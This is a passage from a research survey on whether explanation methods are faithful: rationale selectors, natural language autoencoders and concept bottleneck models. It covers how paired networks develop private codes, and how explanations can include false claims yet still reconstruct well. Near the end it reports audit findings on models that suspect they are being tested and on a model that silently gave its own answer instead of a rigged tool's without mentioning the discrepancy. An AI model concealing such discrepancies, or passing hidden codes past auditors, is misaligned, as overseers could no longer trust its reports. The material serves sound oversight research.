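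They also counted the test reviews that BERT answered correctly even though the extract contained little of what people had marked and a lot of punctuation and function words such as "of" and "the". These made up 12% to 70% of reviews, depending on the thresholds. The higher figures mean little because they include extracts with only 30% punctuation and function words, which are common in ordinary English prose. When punctuation and function words had to make up at least half of the extract, the figure was 12% or 17%. Even these extracts might contain an informative word that the annotators missed, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often codes occur.

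Azzolin, Teso and colleagues trained graph networks that flagged green and violet nodes. These networks also developed their code in normal training, though again under settings that favour small explanations. Nobody has measured how often such codes arise in general, and an overall rate probably wouldn't mean much. Codes should be more common when the extract has to be very short and the selector is strong enough to classify the input by itself.

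### Which part to train first

REAL-X uses the idea behind EVAL-X during training. Its predictor learns only from inputs with randomly hidden features, and its selector learns to choose a few features that let the predictor get the right answer. Because the selector's choices never affect the predictor's weights, the predictor can't learn to decode them. Jethani and colleagues report that training the predictor first, then fitting the selector as an explainer for the frozen predictor, works about as well as training both at once.

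REAL-X also included the deciding feature for every input in the artificial datasets, but it selected more irrelevant features than INVASE or BASE-X. On one dataset, 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for each of the other two methods.

The selector still adapts to the predictor when the predictor is frozen. REAL-X's own predictor was 93.8% accurate on MNIST extracts, while EVAL-X, trained separately in the same way, was 86.7% accurate. The selector had probably learned some choices that suited its own predictor's mistakes.

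Even an extract that is genuine evidence doesn't show how the selector chose it. A review might praise a beer's colour, smell and taste, complain that it was flat, and give it a low rating. The selector could read the whole review, predict a low rating and select "flat". EVAL-X would also predict a low rating from "flat". But the extract doesn't show why the selector set the praise aside, and no test based on the predictor's accuracy could reveal that.

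Ruggeri and Signorelli train the two models separately, in the opposite order. Their method, GenSPP, keeps a population of selectors and freezes each one while it trains a predictor from scratch on that selector's extracts. It scores the selector by how accurate the predictor is and how short and continuous the extracts are. A genetic algorithm then combines and randomly alters the best selectors to produce the next generation. Since every selector gets a new predictor, a poor choice of extracts can't score well merely because an earlier predictor adapted to it.

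Training a new predictor on a frozen selector's extracts deals with interlocking, but it doesn't rule out codes, because the new predictor can learn any code the extracts contain, just as a retrained judge can. Jethani and colleagues' first lemma is about what the loss rewards, not the order of training, and GenSPP also rewards accurate predictions from very short extracts. If a selector signaled the class through its choice of word, GenSPP would give it an excellent score.

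GenSPP may have learned such a code on a collection of social media posts labelled as hateful or normal, where it selected nothing from normal posts. Ruggeri and Signorelli reasonably regard this as a strength, since a normal post contains no hate speech to point out. But the predictor could then recognise a normal post by the empty extract and ignore the selected words in the others. Replacing those words with random ones and checking whether the predictor's answer changed would show whether it ignores them.

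GenSPP's extracts agreed better with human marks than those of four jointly trained models. On the posts, its F1 for agreement was 42.6, against 36.2 for the best of the four, although that model classified the posts better (73.9 against 69.7). GenSPP took 78 minutes to train instead of about four, and the researchers left out posts of more than 30 tokens to save time.

### Opponents that make a code costly

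Other remedies keep joint training and add a network that works against the selector. Yu and colleagues add a third player, a complement predictor that tries to guess the label from the words the selector left out. If the selector has sent a code, all the real evidence is still among those words, and the complement predictor will do well. They therefore require an extract to be comprehensive as well as sufficient and compact, which they write as

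H(Y | rest) ≥ H(Y | extract) + h.

H is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains after reading, so the rest of the text must leave the reader at least h more uncertain than the extract does.

The selector is trained with a penalty of max(Lₚ − L_c + h, 0), where Lₚ is the predictor's loss and L_c is the complement predictor's. If h = 0.5 and the selector uses the code based on the first and last words, both predictors can classify perfectly, so both losses are 0 and the penalty is 0.5. If the selector instead takes all the evidence, the complement predictor can only guess between two classes, so its loss is about 0.69 and the penalty is 0.

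Yu and colleagues prove that an extract which meets all three conditions minimises the selector's loss. But a text may have no such extract. If a film review repeats its verdict in every paragraph, the remaining words will still reveal the verdict after the selector has removed as many as it is allowed. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best solution. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* retested the method on beer reviews and reported F1 scores of 68.2, 66.7 and 50.3, no better overall than those of plain joint training. On film reviews, however, the method raised F1 from 24.1 to 28.0.

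*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains selectors to extract evidence for each class in turn. For the class "negative", one selector takes extracts from negative reviews, and a second takes extracts from positive reviews that are meant to look just as negative. A third network, the discriminator, predicts which kind of review an extract came from. The first selector is trained to make those predictions more accurate, and the second to make them less accurate.

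Suppose that 95% of reviews contain a comma, while "awful" appears in 30% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. If the first selector always picks a comma, the rival can do the same, and the discriminator learns nothing. If the first selector picks "awful" wherever it can, the rival can copy it in only 5% of positive reviews. The first selector therefore does best with words that are more common in negative reviews.

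Chang and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which the words of a text occur independently of one another once the class is known, which is never true of real prose. In their tests, the method had a higher F1 than plain joint training on two aspects of beer but a much lower one on aroma (40.1 against 57.3). They suggest that the passages people marked for aroma often mix praise and criticism, whereas their method selects evidence for one side at a time.

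Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues remove the assumption of independence in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2024). Arthur, the classifier, sees only a few selected features and may decline to answer. Merlin selects features to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana selects them to lead him to a wrong one. If Arthur took a lone first word to mean "negative", Morgana could fool him by showing him only the first word of a positive review.

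Merlin's success rate and Morgana's failure rate, both of which researchers can measure, give a minimum for how much information the selected features carry about the class. The proof doesn't require perfectly trained networks, but it depends on how capable Morgana is compared with Merlin, since a weak Morgana might fail to find the code. The guarantee also gets weaker when features are correlated in certain ways, and the paper tests the method on only two small datasets.

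### Smaller changes to joint training

Some researchers leave the loss almost unchanged and make codes harder to learn. Liu and colleagues noticed that the predictor usually learns faster than the selector and so adapts to bad extracts early. In their test, results were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. In their main proposal, FR, the selector and predictor share the part of the network that reads the text. They prove that at the optimum, this shared network produces the same output for every extract made up only of uninformative words, so a dash could no longer mean "negative".

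FR withstood the planted code much better than plain joint training did, with an F1 of 51.0 compared with 8.8 in the hardest case. But the proof assumes ideal training, and the protection doesn't seem to carry over to other data. When Ruggeri and Signorelli planted a similar code in FR on the social media posts, its F1 fell from 31.2 to 7.2, while its classification score dropped by only about one point. GenSPP kept an F1 of about 43 in the same test, but it had an easier start because only one selector in its population carried the code.

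Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, replace some of the less informative words in the extract with random words during training, before the predictor sees them. If the selector uses a comma to mean "negative", the noise will often replace the comma, so the selector gains little from the code. This method improved agreement with human marks by up to 21% in relative terms and allowed them to use BERT as the selector. But each replacement stays in the original word's position, so the selector could still use a code based on position, such as whether it selects the first or the last word.

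More recent work with pretrained models has mostly aimed at more plausible extracts. Yuan and colleagues use the first seven layers of BERT to select words, discarding some at each of the last two of these layers, and the remaining five to predict. They also train the predictor on the full text to make it less dependent on bad extracts. On aroma, this raised F1 to 64.0, twice the score of plain joint training with BERT. That is a large improvement in agreement with human marks, but it can't show that the predictor relies on what the marked words mean. Holvoet addresses faithfulness more directly by adding the degree of unfaithfulness to the loss, so that the selector is trained against an outside reader as well as its own predictor. The thesis reports that this made extracts more faithful and more plausible. But the selector can also adapt to the outside reader's mistakes during training,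 so an auditor would need another reader that took no part in it.

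## Does a good reconstruction show that a description is true?

A selector can only choose which words of a text to pass on. The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes whole paragraphs, so it has more room to pass on coded information and to say false things. By the standard in Anthropic's announcement of the method, an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, but a false description can also lead to one in two ways.

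Suppose an activation comes from a passage that discusses a trademark dispute but never mentions Ohio, and the verbalizer writes "a trademark dispute in Ohio". If the reconstructor ignores "in Ohio", the words don't make the reconstruction worse, and training may leave them in. But the verbalizer and reconstructor may also have come to use "Ohio" for passages that break off in the middle of a quotation. The word then improves the reconstruction, and training reinforces it. "Ohio" is a private code only in this second case. Both cases mislead an auditor, but a test that finds private codes can miss plain falsehoods, and vice versa.

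### Rewording the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewriting descriptions before the reconstructor read them and measuring how far the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell. If the reconstructor depended on peculiar word choices or on the order of the points, a rewrite that kept the meaning would lower FVE a lot. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

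Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One compressed each description to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute both drops to missing information. That explanation is convincing for the summaries but less so for the contradictions. When two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so a reconstructor that does worse without them may have been using the false one. The rewrite could also have removed a true claim, so the result doesn't prove that there was a code.

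The rewording tests cover only NLAs that had a warm start, which the early runs that ended in gibberish lacked. Even with a warm start, the writing got steadily worse over training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still expect that enough training would probably turn it into a code.

Denamganaï repeated the rewording test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and expected to find a code. Qwen2.5-7B itself, which is outside the pair, reworded the descriptions of 60 activations. The median rewording moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the angle between it and the reconstruction for a different activation. Shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2%, but shuffling also destroys much of the meaning. Using Qwen2.5-7B for the rewording weakens the result a little, because it shares its early training with the verbalizer and probably some habits of phrasing.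 About one rewording in twenty also moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, although a judge model had found the meaning unchanged.

### A model small enough to check completely

In July 2026, Dingeto looked for codes in a setting where every claim is easy to check. He trained small language models on stories generated from a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He took each activation after the first three blanks and before the last two. Because the program fills each blank at random, the activation cannot contain the activity or the ending. He then trained an NLA to describe these activations, starting from correct descriptions.

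To find out which claims the reconstruction depends on, Dingeto changes one claim at a time. The reconstruction score is

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to. A score of 0 is therefore no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With z for the description and z′ for the same description with only claim c changed, the test measures

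Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z′).

If the floor is 0.1 and the cosine is 0.82, the score is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. If changing "trademark" to "copyright" lowers the cosine to 0.73, the score falls to 0.63/0.9 = 0.7, and Δ is 0.1. The test counts a claim as grounded if Δ exceeds a threshold such as 0.05. "Grounded" here means only that the reconstruction depends on the claim, which may still be false.

In one of Dingeto's stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. Only her name was correct in the verbalizer's description, but the reconstruction scored 0.94.

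| Claim in the description | True? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The story is about Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She then paints | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The shell is false, but including it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. The market, the mirror and the painting are also false, and the reconstruction depends on them. The painting is the most revealing. The activation can't contain any information about what Mia does next, so the reconstructor must be getting some other information from the word.

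Dingeto found codes in all five runs of ordinary training, across these stories and a second set about a marketplace. To check that the codes were private to each pair, he gave the pair's descriptions to an independent reconstructor that had never seen any from that pair. In the blanks that carried codes, the original reconstructor depended on 53% to 89% of the words, and the independent one on only 8% to 23%. The independent reconstructor still depended on the true claims, so it was not simply worse at reading. The result also held when the independent reconstructor had learned from differently worded sentences.

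This is strong evidence that the reconstruction objective can produce codes, even when training starts from correct descriptions. It is weaker evidence of how common codes are in large NLAs. Here, each description has five blanks, and the verbalizer cannot infer the last two from the activation. Each of these blanks has eight possible words, so the two models can use the 64 combinations, or 6 bits, to encode anything that helps the reconstruction. A verbalizer that writes several hundred tokens of free text can often state the same information explicitly.

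### Why rewording and swapping can disagree

Rewording a description can expose a code that lies in particular words, punctuation or word order, but not one that lies in the claims themselves, as in Dingeto's stories. Paraphrasing "Mia is at the market" as "Mia has gone to the marketplace", or translating it into French, keeps the reference to a market, so a reconstructor that treats markets as a sign of something else will still do so. Anthropic's tests and Denamganaï's do not rule out a code in the claims.

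An independent reconstructor hasn't learned what the pair means by "market", so swapping it in can expose both kinds. But the swap can miss a code if the new reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's descriptions, because it can learn the convention from them, just as a retrained judge can learn a selector's code. If it trains on the same warm-start summaries as the old one, it will share any odd convention they contain. A weak reconstructor can also make uncoded descriptions look coded. The researcher can catch this by checking, as Dingeto did, that true claims keep their effect.

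Denamganaï reports that Anurin tried something close to a swap on released NLAs. Descriptions by one model's verbalizer remained useful to another model's reconstructor, but the swap reduced accuracy by about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of what these descriptions convey is therefore not private to one verbalizer and its reconstructor. Anurin thinks it is largely a common-sense summary of the preceding text. The part that was lost could be a code, or accurate information that matters more to one model's activations than to the other's.

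### Claims that the reconstruction doesn't need

An NLA without any code could still write descriptions full of falsehoods. Dingeto ran the claim-flip test on the released Qwen NLA, using 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions of activations on web text. The reconstructions were good, with an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Another model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which made grounding look about seven times as common.

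The true figure is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control with topics that the activations were known to contain, the reconstruction score picked out the topic only 28% of the time. Scaling up the 2.1% to match would give 7.5%, but this is a rough guide because the control used topics, not specific facts. Repetition could also hide some grounding. If a description mentions trademarks in three places, changing one still leaves the reconstructor with the other two.

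The result also doesn't mean that 98% of the claims are false. The claim about Mia's name was true, though the reconstruction hardly used it. But a high score isn't evidence for a claim if changing the claim wouldn't affect the score. When Dingeto blanked out all the content words, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.04, while paraphrasing the description lowered it only to 0.75. The reconstructor clearly uses the description, but mostly its general meaning.

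Many of the details may not be in the activation. From a single activation, probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after a correction for guessing, compared with about 18% for the general topic. A truthful verbalizer would leave out details it can't read, but the loss does not reward this.

### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues directly measured how often descriptions made true claims about the text that the explained model was processing. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract these claims from descriptions produced by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and compare them with the text. About 64% of claims about themes were true, but only 28% of claims about named entities, such as people and places, and 24% of claims about details, such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, when a passage was about Korean historical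 records, a description might name a source that the passage didn't mention.

They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related falsehoods harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the effect of deleting a single claim is a poor guide to whether that claim is true. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims helped reconstruction more.

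One possible reason is that a false detail can convey a true theme well. The name of a Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor produce text about Korean history, even if the original passage never cites that chronicle. Deleting the name would harm the reconstruction somewhat, but replacing it with another Korean chronicle's name might make hardly any difference. This would fit both the deletion results and the very low rate in Dingeto's test.

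A 2026 experiment at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, shows that the loss depends little on whether a description is true. Zhang and Turner, whose results Denamganaï summarises, trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm start. One learned from Claude's usual summaries, and the other from statements they had asked Claude to write that were related to the text but false. They then had a language model judge whether the NLAs' claims were true of the text, which they called "plausible".

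| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training made it slightly more truthful but made the normal NLA much less truthful.

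The reconstruction may be good partly because a few true words carry most of the information it needs. Even when Claude invented everything else, it nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly. Another NLA, whose warm start covered only the end of the passage, reached an FVE of 0.67. But false statements can also vary with the text in a regular way, and a reconstructor could learn to work backwards from them, in which case the pair would be using a code. Changing the false claims one at a time, as Dingeto does, would help distinguish these explanations.

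Training can remove some useless text. In another run, every one of Claude's summaries ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer dropped it within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, probably because descriptions had a length limit and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor. A false detail that fits the topic does help, so the same pressure doesn't remove it.

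The fall from 21% to 7.6% may not carry over to larger models, since the false-claim rate in Anthropic's NLAs stayed flat. The two groups' percentages are hard to compare because they used different judges and different rules for scoring claims. But within Zhang and Turner's experiment, the same judge scored both NLAs, which were nearly equal in reconstruction but differed too much in truthfulness for a few mistaken verdicts to explain.

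### More training and rewards for accuracy

An auditor might tolerate false details if better reconstruction made the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether it does in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), following 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B that used four versions of the method. Scores on every task rose sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then diverged over the next 400.

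While reconstruction continued to improve, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word the explained model had learned to conceal, and at naming a concept the researchers had added to its activations. They got worse at suggesting when a piece of prose was written, and at naming a method the model might have used for a mathematics problem it answered without showing its working. Their scores hardly changed on whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

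Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the declining scores may concern information that is in the activation but contributes little to reconstruction. During training, the verbalizer may replace this information with something that affects the vector more, such as a quotation from the text. The flat scores may instead occur because the activation doesn't contain the answer. For example, whether a hint changed the model's answer depends on what the model would have done without it.

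They also added a direct reward for accuracy. After the normal 500 steps, they trained for another 50 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. Claude compared each description with the preceding text and with four continuations that might follow it, and gave the description a score s from 1 to 9. The verbalizer's reward was then

reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4,

with β = 0.0213 at full strength, so the best score added 0.0213 and the worst subtracted the same amount. This made the judge responsible for about half of the variation in the reward. The claims became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was in how often the descriptions named an added concept.

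When Bazzani and Mossing used a similar reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For a passage about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA named two universities that the visible part of the text didn't mention. The NLA trained with the long-term reward described an academic event, probably at a university. This description is more accurate, but an auditor learns less from it. Using the reward only in a short final phase gave most of the benefit with only a small increase in vagueness.

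Even the short phase rewards only claims that a judge can check. Claims about the model's inner state, which an auditor needs most, were neither rewarded nor penalized. The reward may make these claims more accurate as a side effect, but we can't tell from the judge's scores.

Dingeto had less success when he rewarded the released Qwen NLA for grounded claims. Two methods raised the reward, but the separate claim-flip test showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only slightly, from 74.7% to 68.8%. Dingeto concludes that training the explained model itself works better. Like other approaches, this one tries to make activations easier to read.

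### Identifying an activation and explaining it

A description can identify the activation it came from and still be wrong about it. Denamganaï used the reconstructor from the released Qwen NLA to test whether descriptions identify their activations. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the verbalizer's description of an activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The matching description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons.

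The reconstructor did much worse when the alternatives were copies of the right description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, and the margin of error included the 50% expected from guessing. On average, changing a claim increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to new wording than to a false claim.

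This test favours the NLA in one respect, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and its output is compared with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Given how often NLAs get details wrong, some comparisons were probably between two false claims, with no correct choice. The result is therefore better as evidence that changing one claim barely affects reconstruction than as a measure of how well reconstruction distinguishes true claims from false ones.

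In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev says the outputs of his own version of the method are often plausible but very lossy, and are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the test itself. They imagine a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the state and may be enough to reconstruct it, while the second explains what the state does. If someone deleted the second clause, or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the edit changed the reconstructed vector, regardless of which explanation was true.

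Two true descriptions can differ in how much they explain. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that it represented Texas before it answered "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows why Texas matters to the answer. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally. The researchers confirmed the role of Texas by replacing it with California in the model's internal state, and the model then answered "Sacramento". An explanation that got the role of Texas wrong would have failed that test.

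The loss has no term for truth, so this argument is hard to answer on logical grounds. But the reconstructor starts as a language model that has already learned what words mean, so a phrase will often lead it to the right vector because the phrase is roughly true. The 64% accuracy on themes is consistent with this. Researchers have to measure the connection between reconstruction and truth for each type of claim, and it seems weak for details. The deletion and accuracy tests don't measure it for claims about what a state does, because they cover only claims about the text.

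### Recurring themes and outside evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes rather than trusting single claims, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and then checking the resulting hypothesis by another method. When they compared the description at the end of each text with those at earlier positions among the last ten tokens, claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

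A claim that recurs across descriptions is less likely to be an accident of sampling, but the descriptions aren't independent evidence for it. The same verbalizer writes them all, and neighbouring activations have much in common, so a mistaken interpretation could recur as easily as a correct one.

Outside evidence is more persuasive than a good reconstruction. In one audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to run a calculation whose answer was 491, using a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and had relied on its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran, and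 it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

Bazzani and Mossing also found evidence that the descriptions can contain information the explained model can't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The correct answers came from the datasets, so this result doesn't depend on trusting the NLA. However, it concerns facts about the text and its author, not the model's reasons for acting.

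Šekrst and Geld accept the advice to check hypotheses by other means, but point out that such checks work best where auditors need them least. Training data or an attribution graph can confirm why a model answered in Russian or ignored a tool, but there may be nothing comparable to check if an auditor suspects a hidden motive.

The evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects it is being tested illustrates the difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe the suspicion, so they tried to change it. They added a vector to the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its sense of being tested, and mentions of testing in the NLA's descriptions rose or fell as expected. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Mentions of testing fell or stayed the same for all eleven, though some of the differences were too small to mean much.

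These experiments show that the descriptions reflect something real in the model, but Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the usual format of a benchmark could produce the same results. Their objection to the word "belief" is fair, but a developer might still use the descriptions to find evaluations that the model represents as unrealistic.

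Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that explains it, and marking the explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a test. They also want developers to publish how often checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. To test an explanation, an auditor would edit the explanatory clause and run both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the clause. If it changes, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

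The second step is essential, because a private code would pass the first. A word like "market" in the story about Mia changes the reconstruction without being true. But failing the second step wouldn't prove that a clause is false, because adding a vector doesn't always work. The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the couplet's rhyme only about half the time. A success can also mislead, because, as Šekrst and Geld note, a vector made from the word "penalized" may affect the model much as a new instruction would. The changed behaviour would then show what the vector can do, not what the model was thinking before.

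## Do models trained on named concepts pass on information the names leave out?

Natural language autoencoders are hard to check partly because a verbalizer can write anything. In a stricter design, people choose a fixed list of concepts in advance, such as "bone spurs" or "brown wings", and label the training examples with them. The model estimates each concept and then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. Anyone can compare an estimate with the true value, correct it if it is wrong, and see how the prediction changes.

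*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern deep networks. A concept network g turns an input x into the estimates, and a predictor f turns them into the answer, f(g(x)). The two networks together are the explained model, and the estimates are its explanation. In this section, "joint training" therefore means updating the weights of f and g in the same run.

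### Three ways to train the two networks

Under independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels and f learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The two networks meet only after training. Under sequential training, g learns in the same way, and then f learns from g's estimates while g stays frozen. Joint training updates both networks to minimise the average of

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

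where y is the correct answer, cⱼ is the true value of concept j, and L_Y and L_C measure the errors in the answer and in each concept. The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. At λ = 0 the result is an ordinary network, and a very large λ approximates sequential training.

Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes on two tasks. In one, the model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists assess. In the other, it identifies which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. Errors on the knee task are root mean square errors, in grades.

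| Training | Error in knee grade | Species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (read by linear probes) |

Joint training beat sequential training by about four percentage points on birds but did no better on knees. Models trained under all three schemes predicted the bird attributes much better than probes on the ordinary network did, which favours teaching a model the concepts over looking for them afterwards. When the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing, the ordinary network misidentified the species 63% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models, however they were trained.

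The schemes differed more when the researchers replaced estimates with true values to simulate an expert's corrections. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, and the independently trained model was the most accurate after all ten corrections. Corrections also worked best on the independent model for birds. One joint knee model, with λ set to only 0.01, became slightly less accurate when given the true values.

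Part of the trouble on the bird data was that the joint model passed f an unbounded score for each attribute instead of a probability. Corrections worked better when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model that passed probabilities, but that model's error before any correction was 22.4%, so it lost more than half of joint training's advantage.

### How 0.91 and 0.94 can mean different things

An invented example shows how a true value can make a model worse. Suppose two species, A and B, both have brown wings, and "brown wings" is the only concept. An estimate that reflects only whether the wings are brown can't separate the species, so f does best by giving each a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

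Joint training can teach g to output 0.91 for species A and 0.94 for species B. A reader would take either number to mean "brown wings". But f can compute

300 × (estimate − 0.925),

which is −4.5 for A and +4.5 for B. A standard conversion turns these scores into 99% confidence in the right species, and the loss falls to about 0.01. The concept loss hardly discourages this. Under the usual formula, it is −ln 0.91 ≈ 0.094 for one bird and −ln 0.94 ≈ 0.062 for the other. With λ = 0.01, the difference adds 0.0003 to the total.

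Now a birdwatcher looks at a bird of species A, confirms that its wings are brown and sets the estimate to 1. The score becomes 300 × 0.075 = 22.5, and the model predicts species B with certainty. The birdwatcher was right about the wings, but the correction erased the information that f was using.

Researchers call such extra information leakage. In this example it amounts to a private code, like the codes a selector and a predictor can develop. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found a real case almost as extreme. They jointly trained two models to classify images of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted essentially every concept and every class correctly. When the true concept values replaced the estimates, the first model was still always right, but the second was right only about a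 third of the time. Concept accuracy had not revealed the leakage, because estimates of 0.91 and 0.94 count as the same answer.

### How far joint training is to blame

If a bottleneck passes on only the information its concepts name, removing most of the concepts should make the model much worse. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the knee X-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained models with one concept at a time and compared each with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The one-concept column gives the average of their ten results.

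| What the predictor receives | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Estimates from sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Estimates from independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept was nearly as accurate as one with all ten, and far more accurate than predictions made from that concept's true value. Its single number must therefore have carried a good deal of information about arthritis severity beyond what the concept's name describes. On average, the sequential model was only slightly more accurate than predictions from the true values, and the independent model was about as accurate as those predictions. The joint model leaked information even though λ, the weight on concept accuracy, was set to a seemingly reasonable value of 1.

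Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak much more than this. The task was to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help with the task. A predictor trained on the estimates of these concepts should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

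The concept network had never been trained on the odd-or-even labels, so it could not have learned a code for them. But its estimates depended on how much each image resembled a 4 or a 5. A 9 might look more like a 4 than a 0 does, for example, and the predictor learned to use such differences. Sequential training therefore lets the predictor use whatever information the estimates already contain. Joint training can change the estimates themselves to suit the predictor.

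The digits are an extreme case because the concepts never occurred. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of possible images at random, and each concept recorded which side of a division an image fell on. With 100 such concepts and sequential training, the predictor distinguished odd from even digits with 92.4% accuracy using the estimated concept values and 78.3% using the true yes-or-no values. Even the true values of many arbitrary concepts can therefore reveal a lot about an image, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a list of concepts suits the task.

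They also tested joint training with a concept missing. Each example had three hidden numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer half the time, and otherwise the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so a model that uses only the signs of those two numbers can be right at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% whenever λ was 0.1 or less. Each of its two concept estimates could be used to predict the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent. Some leakage remained even when the model had all three concepts and leakage was unnecessary. Each estimate could then be used to predict the concepts it was not supposed to represent, with AUCs of about 0.65.

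Joint training is thus responsible for most of the leakage on the knee X-rays, and it is the only one of the three schemes that can change what a concept represents to suit the task. But sequential training still allows leakage. To prevent it, the predictor must either train on true concept values, so that it never learns to use the extra information, or receive estimates that can't contain any.

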